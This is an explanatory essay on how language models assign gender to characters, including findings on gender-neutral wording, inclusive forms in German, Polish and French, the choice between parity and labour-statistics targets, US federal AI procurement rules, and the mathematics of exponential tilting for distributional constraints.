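*Neutrality Bites* found that most main characters in stories written by language models were gender-neutral, but almost all the rest were male. The researchers asked six models to continue a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" in up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The main character was neutral in 57.2% of them, male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. A University of Washington news release (2026) gives the same figures, rounded.

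The neutral stories either called the animal "it" or repeated a noun such as "the pig". Only two stories in the collection used "they" for a single animal. For comparison, 1,327 readers of the online publication The Pudding completed nearly the same line in an earlier survey. The last column of the table gives the female share of the stories that were not neutral.

| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered stories |
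|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The authors argue that relying on neutrality can make gender bias worse by nearly erasing female characters. The survey of people used only a river setting, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, which were 65.6% neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female. The female share was 79% lower than the survey's 13.4%, while the male share was only 21% lower. If the extra neutral stories had replaced male and female characters in equal proportion, about 8.7% of the stories would still have had a female hero. More neutral wording therefore accounts for less than half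 of the drop in the female share, unless it mainly replaced characters who would otherwise have been female.

There is some evidence that neutral wording replaced female characters. People made cats female more often than any other animal. GPT-5.1 made more than 77% of its dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male, but 78% of its cats neutral. However, comparing the models suggests that neutral wording isn't the only reason for the lack of females. Olmo 3 wrote the most neutral stories, and its gendered stories had the highest share of females. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording less often than people did and still wrote almost no females. If it used neutral wording even less, most of the additional gendered animals would probably be male.

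But neutral wording can hide the imbalance. A developer who checked only how often Mistral avoided gender would see a reassuring 72% and could miss that just nine of its 4,200 stories had a female hero.

The authors suspect that developers encourage neutral wording as a safeguard against bias, but Melanie Walsh, the senior author, acknowledges in the university's release that they can only study most of these models from the outside. Some of the neutral wording also has a simpler explanation, which is that "it" is a normal English pronoun for an animal. People avoided gender in almost half of their stories. The models used neutral wording for 96% of birds, which looks more like a habit of English than a fairness policy.

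These percentages don't apply to stories about workers, since a model can't call a nurse "it" and audits of such stories usually find a surplus of women, but the underlying arithmetic does. If a model writes 100 stories about mechanics, 70 about men and 30 about women, and then makes 60 of the 100 gender-neutral at random, about 28 stories about men and 12 about women remain. The ratio is the same, but a reader sees 18 fewer female mechanics.

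Readers may not picture the other 60 mechanics as neutral, either. In the survey, people who received an animal with no gender made it male three times as often as female. If readers treated neutral stories about mechanics the same way, they would imagine more men than the texts contain.

### The case for neutral wording

A model that has to call every worker "he" or "she" leaves out people who are neither women nor men, even if it uses the two pronouns equally often. Singular "they" leaves room for them but doesn't necessarily make them visible, since a reader may take it to mean only that the writer doesn't know the person's gender. Repeating "the mechanic" instead of using a pronoun does even less to make them visible. About 3% of the people in the animal survey used "they". *Neutrality Bites* concludes that the models removed all identities other than male ones, not just female characters.

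The case for gender-neutral wording is strongest when a text is about a real person. If someone asks for a summary of an email about "the social worker", "she" may be wrong, but a neutral summary doesn't add a gender that the email didn't give. Such mistakes can be harmful. Subramonian and colleagues cite evidence that using the right gender for transgender people prevents psychological distress.

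The same reasoning counts against neutral wording when the person's pronoun is known. *ProText* accepts neutral pronouns in its scoring, but notes that using them for someone who has stated a preference for "she" or "he" can be disrespectful. A model that always wrote "they" to avoid assumptions would therefore misgender some people.

Neutral wording may also reduce differences in how texts portray women and men. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, found that generated children's stories contained 55% more appearance-related attributes when the main character was a girl than when the character was a boy. If the prompt mentions only "a child" and the story stays neutral, the model has no stated gender to react to. That might help, but the comparison between girls and boys doesn't show how models describe children whose gender is unstated, and a model could write about them as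 it writes about boys.

*Neutrality Bites* supports inclusive language and the representation of people outside the two main genders, but it objects to neutral wording as the default whenever gender is unclear. It recommends that audits count neutral characters without treating them as the goal. An audit could do this by reporting the shares of female, male and neutral characters separately.

### Languages that mark gender on nouns

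Neutral wording is harder in languages whose nouns usually show a person's gender. In German, the masculine plural "Tierärzte" (vets) traditionally also covers mixed groups. Writers who want to include everyone may use "Tierärzt*innen", where the asterisk also stands for people who are neither women nor men.

Bartl and colleagues ran a German version of their experiment on one model. "Männer" (men) was always the most probable continuation, even when the first sentence was about female vets. Inclusive forms still raised the probabilities of both "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (people), and the asterisk form raised the probability of "Frauen" the most. None of the forms made "Personen" more probable than "Frauen", perhaps because most of them contain the feminine ending "-innen".

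Polish makes full neutrality even less practical, because verbs and adjectives have to agree with the noun. Even "osoba" (person) is grammatically feminine. Wróblewska and Żuk therefore avoid the term "gender-neutral" and aim for "gender-inclusive" Polish, which mostly means naming both genders. "They walked" becomes "szli i szły", with the masculine and feminine verb forms side by side. Such pairs account for nearly 78% of the changes in their data. Naming both genders keeps women visible, unlike an English "they", but it makes sentences longer. Their data contains no forms for people who are neither women nor men, since Polish has no settled standard for such forms.

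They fine-tuned several models on 23,532 examples in which human editors had rewritten ordinary Polish in inclusive form. They then measured precision, the share of a model's changes that matched the editors' version, and recall, the share of the editors' changes that the model made. F1 combines the two. These are the results for Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
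|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40% | 0.74% | 0.52 |
| Original model with detailed English guidelines | 1.73% | 15.34% | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned model | 72.68% | 65.09% | 68.68 |
| Model fine-tuned and tested with the same guidelines | 58.67% | 59.24% | 58.95 |

The original model's precision partly reflects the scoring method, which penalises any new word that isn't in the editors' version, even in a harmless paraphrase. Recall is a fairer comparison, and by that measure detailed guidelines still achieved far less than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and testing with the guidelines gave worse results than fine-tuning without them. The fine-tuned model missed about a third of the necessary changes, so an editor would still have to check its work. Its score on a test of general knowledge in Polish fell by less than one percentage point.

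Translation from English raises a further problem, because the model first has to recognise that "they" refers to one person. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested this in *FairTranslate* with 2,418 English sentences about 62 occupations and their French translations. Each sentence has a male, a female and an inclusive version. In one inclusive version, "this dietitian" should become "ce.tte diététicien.ne", which combines the masculine and feminine forms. The French equivalent of singular "they" is "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she).

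When simply asked for a translation, the four models used such forms in at most five of the 806 inclusive sentences. Jourdan and colleagues then told the models that they were free of gender bias and gave them examples of inclusive French. Llama 3.3 70B did best, using inclusive forms in 86 sentences (11%), while Mistral 7B used them in two. The prompt may have lowered these numbers because it also told the models to use inclusive forms only when explicitly asked, and the usual masculine or feminine form otherwise. The researchers added the instruction about the usual forms because mentioning inclusive French had led the models to make every sentence neutral.

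Unfamiliarity with new French forms doesn't explain all the errors. In a separate analysis of 246 sentences containing singular "they", the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, usually translated the pronoun as a plural, most often the masculine "ils". One sentence about a single dietitian, for example, became a sentence about several. Even with the more detailed prompts, Gemma produced plurals in nearly half of the sentences, and the other models often did worse. Only a few of the English sentences could reasonably have a plural meaning. The models could have avoided the problem by leaving out the pronoun, which the researchers accepted as a correct translation.

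## What shares of women and men should the texts show?

A developer who wants to change how often a model writes lawyers as women has to choose a target. The four common choices are equal numbers of women and men in every job, the shares in labour statistics, no gender unless someone has stated one, and whatever the user asks for. The best choice depends on the purpose of the text. Suppose a publisher has a model write children's stories about a lawyer, and a researcher has a model simulate a survey of 1,000 American lawyers by inventing each respondent and answering as that person. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that women make up 40% of American lawyers.

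The choice of target can determine whether a model counts as biased. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as the distance between a model's gender shares and the target shares. They tested five Llama and Qwen chat models and found no bias when the target was equal shares, but notable bias when the target was based on American employment figures for 2024.

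Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, found nearly the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same models. They prompted it repeatedly and counted the genders in its answers. On average, its shares of women and men differed from American employment figures by 13 percentage points and from equal shares by 36.

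The difference in methods may explain this. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared how well each chat model predicted short sentences with male and female words, rather than having the models write text. If they averaged the prediction error over the tokens in each sentence, as is usual, the result would understate large differences. For example, if a model found the female version of an eight-token sentence five times as probable as the male version, the share of women should be 83%, but the averaged measure would give 55%.

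### The case for each target

The parity target requires texts to show equal numbers of women and men in each job. The best argument for it is that a request for a story about a lawyer contains no reason to prefer either gender, so any consistent preference comes from the model. Jiang and colleagues use this reasoning for their equal-shares setting and give educational texts as an example of where someone might want it. The target also needs no data and stays the same in every country and year.

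However, equal shares misrepresent the current workforce. According to Jiang and colleagues, women held about 4% of American construction and extraction jobs in 2024. A reader who learned about these jobs from texts with equal shares would overestimate the proportion of women about twelvefold.

A labour-statistics target avoids that mistake. It copies the share of women employed in a job in a named country and year. Shrestha and Srinivasan argue that models that don't reflect reality are likely to mislead people. They point out that psychologists treat a belief that matches reality as accurate, while computer scientists often count any departure from an even split as bias. About 92% of American dental assistants are women, and a model that reproduced this figure would be biased by the computer scientists' standard but not by the psychologists'.

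But there is no single set of labour statistics. Jiang and colleagues had to use separate figures for Britain and the United States. A developer with users worldwide would have to pick a country or work out which one each user had in mind, then update the figures as the workforce changed. Job titles also don't always match official categories, as Gadhia and colleagues found with entrepreneurs.

Labour statistics also reflect past exclusion, because today's workforce includes people who started their careers decades ago, when women had less access to many professions. If a model reproduces the current shares, its texts make the results of that exclusion look normal, and later models may be trained on those texts.

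When writing neutral text, the model leaves out any gender that nobody has stated, so it does not have to guess. This suits texts about real people better than fiction, where it can leave few characters that readers know are women.

The last option is to let the user decide, since the user knows what the text is for. Shrestha and Srinivasan, and Jiang and colleagues, both treat the target as something a user can set. But most people ask for one story and don't mention gender, so the model still needs a default. They also never see the pattern across everyone else's stories, so they have no reason to object to it.

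In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving users options in such cases. Their example is the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A translation program can show both versions and let the user choose. This works well for a single sentence, but a publisher ordering 500 stories would probably prefer to set the shares of women and men once.

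### A children's story about a lawyer

Equal shares of women and men are the best default for the publisher. A story about a female lawyer doesn't imply how many lawyers are women, so equal shares don't make the stories inaccurate. The publisher may also want children to see the job as open to everyone, and equal shares serve that aim better than the workforce's actual shares.

The choice between these two targets makes little difference for lawyers but a large one for construction workers. Out of 100 stories about lawyers, 50 would have a female lawyer under the parity target and 40 under the labour-statistics target. For construction workers, the numbers would be 50 and 4.

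The parity target should apply only when the request leaves gender open. If a child asks for a story about "my mum, who is a lawyer", the lawyer should be a woman every time. A story set in a courtroom in 1900 should also reflect the period, when nearly all lawyers were men. Gender-neutral wording is possible in a short story but awkward in a long one, and an illustrator will probably give the lawyer a gender anyway.

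### A simulated survey of lawyers

The researcher wants the sample to resemble real American lawyers, so the labour-statistics target is the natural choice. Suppose 30% of female lawyers and 20% of male lawyers would say that they have considered leaving the profession. A sample with 40% women gives an overall figure of 24%, which is correct. A sample with equal shares gives 25%. In general, the error is:

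error = (share of women in the sample − real share) × (women's rate − men's rate)

The one-point error for lawyers is small because the real share is close to half. If construction workers answered in the same way, the correct figure would be 20.4%, but equal shares would still give 25%.

The usual objections to labour statistics are weaker here because the researcher has already chosen a country and a year, and past exclusion is part of what the survey should describe. Each respondent should still have a 40% probability of being a woman, with no quota for the whole sample. In a real random sample of 1,000 lawyers, the number of women would usually fall between about 370 and 430.

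Equal shares can still be useful in a survey. If the researcher knows each respondent's gender, they can count each woman as 0.8 of a person and each man as 1.2, which brings the overall figure back to 24%. Someone studying female construction workers might ask for equal shares because a realistic sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 women.

Weighting can't help if one gender is missing, as in the profiles by DeepSeek V3.1 that van der Linden and colleagues collected, where everyone in a typical occupation had the same gender. It can't help with neutral respondents either, since the researcher wouldn't know which weight to apply. Even with the right gender share, the simulated lawyers may not answer as real ones would.

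### People who are neither women nor men

Targets for women and men usually leave out non-binary people. Shrestha and Srinivasan measure gender with 11 pairs of male and female words, and the employment figures they use divide workers into women and men. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender as binary is too simple, but do so to keep their experiments clear, although their method can handle more than two categories.

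A third share, for non-binary characters, is harder to set. Labour statistics that count only women and men don't provide a number, and equal thirds would make non-binary lawyers far more common in stories than in life. A publisher could choose a small share, such as 2%, but that would be a judgement about how visible non-binary people should be. A user can still ask for a non-binary character.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

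The parity target resembles demographic parity, a standard fairness criterion for programs that make decisions about people. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions for each group:

P(D = 1 | woman) = P(D = 1 | man)

Here D = 1 is a favourable decision, such as an invitation to an interview. If an employer's program invites 30% of female applicants, it must also invite 30% of male applicants, whatever their qualifications.

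Fictional characters don't apply for jobs, but the model assigns them one, and we can treat that assignment as the decision. Demographic parity then means that each job is equally common among female and male characters. If every character is a woman or a man, Bayes' rule gives:

P(job | woman) = P(woman | job) × P(job) / P(woman)

Under the parity target, P(woman | job) is one half for every job, so P(woman) is also one half. These halves cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(job | woman) equals P(job). The same is true for men, so a model that meets the parity target also satisfies demographic parity.

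Demographic parity doesn't guarantee equal representation of women and men. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about lawyers and 100 about nurses, with 70 women in each set. Half of the 140 women are lawyers, and so are half of the 60 men. This satisfies demographic parity because the model doesn't associate either job with a gender, but men are still under-represented. The parity target is stricter because it rules out both stereotyped association and unequal representation. A labour-statistics target breaks demographic parity whenever the real share of women differs between jobs.

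Equalised odds is a criterion for decisions that can be right or wrong:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, woman) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, man), for y = 0 and y = 1

Y is the correct answer, which for a lender might be whether a borrower would repay a loan. Among borrowers who would repay, the lender's program must approve the same proportion of women as of men, and likewise among those who wouldn't. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to those who would repay.

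An invented lawyer has no true gender, so there is nothing to use as Y. Shrestha and Srinivasan mention demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity as ways to express an equal distribution, but only the first applies to fiction. The simulated survey has a correct overall share of women but no correct gender for any one respondent. Equalised odds suits tasks with a known answer, such as identifying a real person's profession from a biography.

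### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research too often treats any difference between groups as unfair. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong. They call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as the ideal.

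They also distinguish tests by whether the question is descriptive (about facts) or normative (about values). In a correlation test, the prompt doesn't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a story about a lawyer doesn't specify this either, so the request alone doesn't determine which target is right.

Wang and colleagues didn't build a benchmark for such open-ended requests, because they considered them too underspecified. They built four descriptive benchmarks and four normative ones, each with 1,000 questions in which the groups differ and 1,000 in which they don't. One descriptive benchmark asks which groups are over-represented in an occupation. One normative benchmark asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation. They calculated two scores:

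difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of real differences for which the model picks the right group. F is the number of times it picks a group when there is no relevant difference. A model that picks the right group for 600 real differences, and picks a group 300 times when there is no relevant difference, scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.67 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

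The team tested ten models in late 2024, all of which are now old. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

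These results are a warning for anyone who adopts the parity target. A model that makes half of its fictional lawyers women should still answer "40%" when asked what share of real lawyers are women. A general instruction to treat women and men alike could make that answer wrong, so a developer would have to test both the fiction and the factual answers.

The benchmark scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how well models handle gender alone. The normative questions also depend on contested values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject many of the "correct" answers about representation. Wang and colleagues accept that users may want to choose different benchmarks.

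### Who decides in practice?

The developer usually sets the default, though not always on purpose. Nobody knows exactly why recent models write about so many women, so the current shares may not reflect a target anyone chose. A company that builds on the model can add its own instructions, and users can ask for a particular gender.

Governments can influence the choice as customers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which restricts the language models that American federal agencies may buy. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a destructive ideology, and its description of DEI in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

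That phrase appears in the order's statement of purpose, while its requirements are two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" forbids them to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

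It is unclear how this applies to a gender target. The order doesn't define "manipulation", and a developer could be accused of manipulating representation for training a model to make half of its lawyers women, or for reducing the share from 80% to 40% to match labour statistics. The order's examples are images that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and historical facts can show that such images are wrong. The truth-seeking principle could plausibly cover a simulated survey, but a request for a children's story isn't a request for facts. A share that the user requested would probably fall under the exception.

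The order applies to federal purchases, so the publisher is free to choose any target. It could still affect the publisher indirectly if a developer sold the same model to the government and to other customers.

The main guidance is a memo by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" and doesn't mention the representation of women and men. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for documents such as system cards and may ask for the results of bias tests. A Lawfare article criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

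The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, first proposed stricter wording. Its February draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat companies' tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

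GSA then removed most of that language. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually to requests for information, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

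The order has no expiry date, and the softer GSA clause didn't repeal it. Vought's memo runs until 11 December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo on 20 October 2026 that they must comply with both the order and Vought's memo. In December 2026, federal agencies therefore still have to apply the two principles, but neither the order nor Vought's memo sets a share of women and men.

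One official text points partly in the other direction. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to the department's contracting officers, contains a contract clause that requires companies to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". If the government finds material bias, the company must propose and carry out a remedy at its own expense. Such bias could include making nearly all nurses women, but the clause doesn't require balanced representation or specify what a model's output should be compared with. A model that made 90% of nurses women might pass a test based on labour statistics but fail one based on equal shares.

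## How is a constraint on a model's whole output written down?

A developer who has chosen a target share must state it precisely enough for a computer to act on. The usual method scores every text by the gender of its main character and requires the average score to equal a target. It then looks for the distribution of texts that meets this requirement while changing the starting model as little as possible. The solution is a short formula that makes texts about one gender more probable and texts about the other less probable.

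In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, to write children's stories that begin "Once upon a time there was a lawyer". Only 18% of the stories had a female lawyer, although women made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the other 82% all have a male lawyer.

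### Scoring the stories

Let x be a story and h(x) its score:

h(x) = −1 if the lawyer is a man, 0 if the story is neutral, +1 if the lawyer is a woman

The average score over everything the model might write is the share of women minus the share of men. For the lawyer stories, it is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. Under the parity target the two shares are equal, so the constraint is:

E[h(x)] = 0

E stands for the average over the model's distribution. If the target is 41% women and there are no neutral stories, the average has to be 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18.

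The scores come from a gender detector, so the constraint is only as accurate as the detector. Smith and colleagues' detector checks whether the second sentence starts with a pronoun such as "she". If it doesn't, the detector looks for a title or a recognisably male or female name in the first sentence. A story with none of these clues scores 0, whether it is neutral or the detector missed the gender. Systematic errors also shift the result. If a detector labelled every woman correctly but labelled 10% of the men as women, a model that met the parity target by the detector's scores would actually write about women in only about 44% of its stories.

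In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) call a requirement on each text "pointwise" and a constraint on an average over texts "distributional". In their example, every text has to be about sports, and half of the texts have to mention a female character. Both rules can be written as averages if a text scores 1 when it has the property and 0 when it doesn't. The average must be 1 for sports and 0.5 for female characters. A program could enforce the sports rule by discarding every text on another subject, but discarding every text without a female character would raise that average to 1.

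### The smallest change that meets the target

Many distributions meet the parity target, and some of them are useless. A model could alternate between two stories, one about a lawyer named Ben and one about a lawyer named Mary, and never write anything else. To exclude such solutions, researchers add a second demand, which is that the new distribution stay as close as possible to the starting model:

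minimise KL(q, p) subject to E_q[h(x)] = t

Here p is the starting model's distribution, q is the new one, t is the target average, and KL(q, p) is the KL divergence of q from p. If each of the two repeated stories had a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the starting model, the two-story model would have a divergence of about 91 nats. Khalifa and colleagues explain that staying close to the starting model preserves the quality of its language.

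The solution is an exponential tilt of the starting model:

q*(x) = p(x) e^(αh(x)) / Z

The coefficient α is chosen so that the average equals the target. Z is the sum of p(x) e^(αh(x)) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Before dividing by Z, the formula multiplies the probability of every story about a woman by e^α and every story about a man by e^(−α), and leaves the probability of neutral stories unchanged.

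For the lawyer stories to reach parity, the two genders must end up with equal weight:

0.18 e^α = 0.82 e^(−α)

α = ½ ln(0.82/0.18) = 0.758

Each side of the first equation is then 0.384, so Z is 0.768, and dividing gives 50% women and 50% men. Overall, each story about a woman becomes 2.78 times as probable as before, and each story about a man 0.61 times as probable. The change costs:

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.18) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.82) = 0.263 nats

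Matching the real share of female lawyers requires a KL divergence of only 0.143 nats from the original model, a little over half as much. The table shows how the coefficient and the divergence grow as the target moves further from the starting share of 18%.

| Target share of women | Target average of h | Coefficient α | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (no change) | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 41% | −0.18 | 0.576 | 0.143 |
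| 50% | 0 | 0.758 | 0.263 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.857 | 1.238 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 3.056 | 1.644 |
| 100% | 1 | none | 1.715 |

The size of α depends on how far apart the scores are. If stories about women scored 1 and stories about men scored 0, as in a worked example by Smith and colleagues, the parity coefficient would double to 1.516 because the scores would be half as far apart. It would then equal the difference between the log-odds that a story is about a woman at the target and in the starting model.

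### What the tilt does to a story

The formula applies to whole stories, but it can mainly change the choice of a single word. Smith and colleagues' prompt ends with "a lawyer named", so the next word is a name. Suppose the name determines the lawyer's gender, and the starting model chooses "Ben" 40% of the time and "Mary" 5% of the time. The parity tilt lowers "Ben" to 24.4% and raises "Mary" to 13.9%. Every continuation after a given name has the same score, so the rest of the story has the same probabilities as under the starting model.

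A program can also produce the tilted distribution without changing the model, by discarding some of its drafts. For the lawyer stories, it would keep every story about a woman and keep each story about a man with a probability of 0.18/0.82, or about 22%. Half of the kept stories would then be about women, and the model would have to write almost three drafts for every story kept. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) develops a more general version for tasks such as generating biographies of scientists, half of them women. That version is only approximate when there is no known limit on how much the tilt can raise a text's probability. For the lawyer stories, the tilt raises it by a factor of at most 2.78, so discarding drafts gives the exact distribution.

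Because the tilt preserves the proportions among stories about women, it also preserves faults in how those stories portray women. If half of the female lawyers in the starting model's stories are junior assistants, half of them still will be after the correction. Changing this would require another constraint with its own score.

### When does a tilt exist?

Smith and colleagues require the target to lie strictly inside the range of averages that reweighting the starting model's texts could produce. If the starting model sometimes writes about women and sometimes about men, that range runs from −1 to 1, and a tilt exists for every target between those two numbers.

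No finite coefficient works at the ends of the range. A share of 100% women, for example, would require an infinite one, so the last row of the table has none. A closest distribution still exists, and it is the starting model with all stories that aren't about women removed.

Reweighting also can't produce stories that have zero probability under the starting model. If that model gave zero probability to stories about female lawyers, reweighting could reach an average of 0 only by making every story neutral, and if neutral stories also had zero probability, the target would be impossible. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the target is usually reachable, but it can require a large change to the model's distribution. If one story in 10,000 is about a woman and the rest are about men, parity requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the starting model, about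 15 times as much as in the lawyer example.

### Why no other distribution is closer

The proof is short. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) shows that it relies only on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it needs no calculus.

Dividing the tilt formula by p(x) and taking logarithms gives:

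ln(q*(x)/p(x)) = αh(x) − ln Z

If a distribution q meets the target, the average of h over texts drawn from q is t, so the average of the right-hand side is αt − ln Z. This number is the same for every distribution that meets the target, including q*, for which the average is by definition KL(q*, p).

The logarithm of q/p is the sum of the logarithms of q/q* and q*/p. Averaging both parts over the texts of q gives:

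KL(q, p) = KL(q, q*) + KL(q*, p)

Any distribution that meets the target therefore diverges from the original model by as much as the tilt does, plus its own divergence from the tilt. That extra divergence is zero only if the distribution is the tilt. Khalifa and colleagues call the equation a Pythagorean identity, because the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle.

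Suppose a model makes 50% of its lawyers women but names all of them Mary, and a quarter of the starting model's female lawyers had that name. This adds 0.5 ln 4 = 0.693 nats to the tilt's divergence, for a total of 0.957. Both this model and the tilt satisfy the parity constraint, but the tilt has a lower divergence from the starting model.

The result is much older than language models. Smith and colleagues credit statisticians' work on the maximum entropy problem in the 1950s. Dymetman notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

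### What happens to neutral stories?

The calculation changes slightly if some of the stories are neutral. Let m, n and f be the starting shares of male, neutral and female stories. Under the tilt, their weights become m e^(−α), n and f e^α. Parity requires the first and last to be equal, so e^α = √(m/f), and each gender ends up with the weight:

f √(m/f) = m √(f/m) = √(mf)

The total weight is Z = n + 2√(mf), and the new neutral share is:

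n / (n + 2√(mf))

Imposing parity never lowers the neutral share. The geometric mean √(mf) is at most the ordinary average (m + f)/2, so the total weight Z = n + 2√(mf) is at most n + m + f, which is 1. The new neutral share is n/Z, so it is at least n. It equals n only if the model was already balanced, had no neutral stories, or had only neutral stories. The KL divergence of the balanced model from the original is −ln Z.

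Suppose 10% of the lawyer stories are neutral and the rest keep the 82 to 18 ratio of men to women, so that m = 0.738 and f = 0.162. Each gender's weight is then 0.346, and the total, including the neutral stories, is 0.792. Dividing by this total raises the neutral share to 12.6% and gives women and men 43.7% each. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is 0.234 nats.

That is a small rise, but it would be much larger for a more one-sided job. If 89% of the stories about carpenters had a man, 10% were neutral and 1% had a woman, the parity tilt would raise the neutral share to 34.6% and give women and men 32.7% each. Neutral stories help to meet the target because moving weight to them from stories about men also reduces the imbalance. *Neutrality Bites* argues that neutral wording hides women, and a developer who shares that worry may not want so many more neutral stories.

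A second constraint can hold the neutral share at 10%, which leaves women and men with 45% each. The tilt then has two coefficients, one for each constraint. The divergence from the original model rises only from 0.234 to 0.237 nats for lawyers, but from 1.24 to 1.41 nats for carpenters.

The rule of least divergence also excludes a model that writes only neutral stories, although its average score is 0. If 10% of the original model's stories are neutral, the closest all-neutral distribution diverges from the original by −ln 0.10 = 2.30 nats, almost ten times as much as the tilted distribution does. A training method based only on the difference between women and men would treat the two distributions as equally good.

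Neutral stories complicate a labour-statistics target too. An average of −0.18 requires only that the share of men exceed the share of women by 18 percentage points. If 10% of stories are neutral before the tilt, the tilt that meets this target gives 34.8% women, 52.8% men and 12.4% neutral stories. Women are then 39.7% of the lawyers with a gender, slightly below the intended 41%. Scoring each woman +0.59, each man −0.41 and each neutral story 0 fixes this, because an average of zero then guarantees a ratio of 41 women to 59 men, however many stories are neutral.

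### Why not just reward stories about women?

Reinforcement learning normally scores texts one at a time. If each story gets a reward of 1 when the lawyer is a woman and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the share of lawyers who are women. Training to maximise this reward would push that share past 50% and towards 100%.

It would also gain no extra reward for keeping the stories varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that every distribution containing only rewarded texts earns the maximum reward, even one that contains a single text.

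Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise:

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q, p)

Here r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best distribution is proportional to p(x) e^(r(x)/β), which is again an exponential tilt, with coefficient 1/β. A KL penalty therefore produces a distribution of the right form, but it hits the target only if β has exactly the right value.

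For the lawyer stories, that value is 0.659. A stronger penalty of 1 would give 37% women, while a weaker one of 0.5 would give 62%, and 0.1 would give more than 99.9%. As the penalty β approaches zero, the result approaches the starting model with all stories about men removed.

The right value also differs between professions. If 90% of a model's nurses are women, the setting that balances the lawyers would raise that share to 97.6%. To balance the nurses, the developer would have to reward stories about men.

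Dymetman shows that one can specify the desired share of rewarded texts and calculate β from it. Smith and colleagues similarly calculate α first and then use αh(x) as the reward. A reward for individual stories can therefore produce the right overall share if someone first measures the starting share and calculates the coefficient from it. An error in that measurement makes the final share wrong too. If 18% of the lawyers in a sample of 100 stories are women but the true share is 22%, the coefficient calculated from the sample, 0.758, would produce 56% women instead of 50%.

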